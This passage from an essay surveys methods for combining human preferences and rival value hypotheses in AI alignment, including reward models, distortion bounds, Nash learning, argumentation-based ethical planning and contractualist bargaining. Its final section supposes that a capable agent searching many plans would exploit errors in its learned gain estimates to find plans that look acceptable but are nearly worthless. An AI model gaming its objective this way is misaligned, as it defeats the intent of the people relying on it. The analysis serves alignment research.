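The standard model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the cases. The alternative model learns a distribution of possible scores for each answer, which is wide when the objectives conflict. Ranking answers by the lowest percentile of this distribution roughly halved the failures compared with the standard model, but lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

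This rule is cautious, since an objective that guided even a small fraction of the comparisons can lower an answer's score. But it still depends on a common scale, which the model creates for both objectives. The experiment also tested only the reward models' preferences, not chatbots trained with them.

### How much average utility is lost

If we assume that people's utilities are comparable, we can measure how much average utility is lost by using only comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

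Their users make noisy comparisons, and the noise helps because it makes win rates depend partly on strength of preference. A parameter β measures how reliably a user picks the answer they prefer. If β is low, someone who slightly prefers A to C will often choose C, while someone who strongly prefers C to A will still usually choose C. Dividing the utilities in the three-option example by 10 puts them on this scale. At β = 2, C has the highest average win rate, 0.58 against 0.52 for A. At β = 10, users almost always pick the answer they prefer, and A leads by 0.59 to 0.52.

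Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. At β = 10, even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average utility. The distortion of Borda scoring is at least about β when β is large. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Under that requirement, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

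Nash learning from human feedback, again named after the equilibrium, is the method that reaches the lower bound. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, and it uses no reward model. When the policy doesn't have to stay close to the original model, it is the maximal lottery from voting theory. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this lottery partly because it always picks an answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one.

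That property also means that maximal lotteries don't protect minorities in proportion to their size. With reliable labellers, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always picks A and the other 40% get their worst answer. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for average utility, but it can still leave a large minority with nothing.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups by letting the system give different answers to different users. Their method trains one policy that accounts for the groups each user belongs to, even if these overlap, and achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best fixed lottery would have been, on average, 8% better for it than the new method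 (a distortion of 1.08) and 28% better than Nash learning (1.28).

### From people to hypotheses

All of this work except the experiment with two objectives combines people's preferences. The Borda theorem also holds exactly for value hypotheses if we replace the share of labellers with credence. Suppose an agent generates training data by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and recording which of two options ranks higher under that hypothesis. A standard reward model trained on these comparisons will rank the options by credence-weighted Borda score.

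An agent that already has the utility functions has no reason to do this, because it would throw away information it has and labellers never supplied. The distortion results carry over less well, because they measure the loss of average utility on a common scale, which an agent with rival hypotheses lacks. Brodkey and colleagues' solution doesn't carry over, because a company can serve each group a different coffee, but an agent facing one decision can't give each hypothesis its own outcome.

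The voting analogy has limits even when the voters are people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and the model itself changes while the data are being collected. A proof about a fixed set of answers doesn't cover new answers the model produces as it optimises its score.

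### Planning by argument

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner that ranks several ethical theories by priority, allowing ties, and uses no credences. It first discards dominated plans. Each possible outcome of a remaining plan then counts as an argument for that plan. An outcome of a rival plan attacks this argument if, under some theory, that outcome is better and the rival plan was also expected to do better. A higher-priority theory can block the attack if it favors the plan under attack. For each plan, the planner multiplies the number of attacks on each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

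In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. More insulin will arrive in 200 minutes. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance. When a theory that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's have equal priority, Hal steals the insulin. He still steals it if the planner adds an absolute ban on stealing with the same priority, although the total for his plan rises from 0.109 to 0.237. When Carla's welfare has priority, no risk to her is acceptable, so Hal waits at home, where he is almost certain to die.

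Multiplying one theory's utilities by 100 would change none of the attacks, so the argument stage needs no common scale. But it uses only the order of outcomes within each theory. When each plan's outcome is certain and the theories have equal priority, the number of attacks on a plan is the number of plans each theory ranks above it, summed across theories. If no theory ranks two plans equally, this is equivalent to Borda scoring with equal weights. A, B and C would all tie with two attacks each, and adding undominated near-copies could change the result.

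The priority order is also a crude substitute for credence, because it can rank two theories equally or put one entirely above the other but can't represent a 60–40 split. The test had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

### Simulated bargaining

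In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems act on the agreements that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions. Finding such an agreement takes a lot of effort, so the system would choose between methods that take less effort and methods that are more accurate. It could follow a stored rule in a routine case, simulate a negotiation in an unfamiliar one, or ask people to negotiate in person. They report that a simple prompt can encourage a language model to make this trade-off.

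One proposal is to measure the quality of an agreement by the Nash product of people's gains. The system would choose the method with the highest expected product, minus a penalty for the computing it uses. This choice depends on the units of utility, even though ranking agreements by the Nash product alone does not. Suppose a stored rule gives a product of 5 with no penalty, while a simulated negotiation gives a product of 7 with a penalty of 3. The rule wins by 5 to 4. If we multiply one person's utilities by 100, the products become 500 and 700, and the negotiation wins by 697 to 500. Using the logarithm of the product would solve this, because a change of units would add the same amount to both methods' scores. The designer would still have to decide how much computing a given improvement is worth.

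An agent could use the same scheme for value hypotheses by following rules in routine cases and bargaining in the rest. But the Nash rule's proportional floor would apply only when the agent bargained, so an improbable hypothesis would have no protection if the agent mistook an unusual decision for a routine one.

### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil built a formal model for a firefighting robot but did not test it in an experiment. In the model, the robot's credence in a theory depends on the action it is evaluating, because some evaluations are less reliable than others. The robot multiplies each credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the credences for each action to add up to 1.

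In one version, the robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of every action, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating otherwise. The robot is bad at calculating, so any evaluation that depends on calculation gets a reliability factor of 0.1. Only two-level utilitarianism's evaluation of saving the patient gets a factor of 1, because it comes from a rule.

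| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Value under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value under two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient, but the weighted sum is higher for saving the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation of unanimity can arise with expected utility and with a broad class of other rules if the context can change the credences freely.

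They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

The defence is not convincing when an agent is choosing between actions. The robot compares two actions under the same two theories, and the weights differ only because it calculates badly. That is a reason to doubt its utility estimates, not act utilitarianism. If it corrected the estimates within each theory and kept one set of credences, the weighted sum could never reverse a ranking on which both theories' corrected values agree.

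Credences that vary by action also make the problem of units worse, because the agent needs a common zero point as well as a common unit. With ordinary credences, adding a constant to one hypothesis's utilities never changes the choice. In this example, adding 10 to both values under act utilitarianism changes the totals to 8.2 and 3.9, so the robot saves the insulin. Nash bargaining wouldn't help, because if the exponents differed between options, multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by k would multiply the options' scores by different factors.

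### Untested under strong optimisation

Ecoffet and Lehman left more realistic environments to future work. Later experiments used larger models only to study human feedback or, through prompting, to simulate agreements between people. None of them put Nash bargaining between value hypotheses in control of a capable agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans. Demski expects mixtures of learned values to fail in such an agent.

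One reason to expect trouble is that the proportional floor applies to the gains the agent calculates, and a capable agent would calculate them with learned models that contain errors. The product is most sensitive to small gains, so errors there matter most. For example, an agent might overestimate a plan's gain by 0.9 under a hypothesis with credence 0.4. This raises the plan's score by about 5% if the true gain is 7, but multiplies it by 2.5 if the true gain is 0.1. A search through many plans would therefore tend to find plans that look acceptable but are nearly worthless under some hypothesis. Gains also depend on the worst outcome under each hypothesis, which a well-behaved agent seldom observes and may estimate badly.

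A useful experiment would give an agent learned approximations of several known utility functions, then increase the number of plans it searches. The experimenters could check whether the true gain under each function stays above its floor, and whether a weighted sum with a rough common scale does better.
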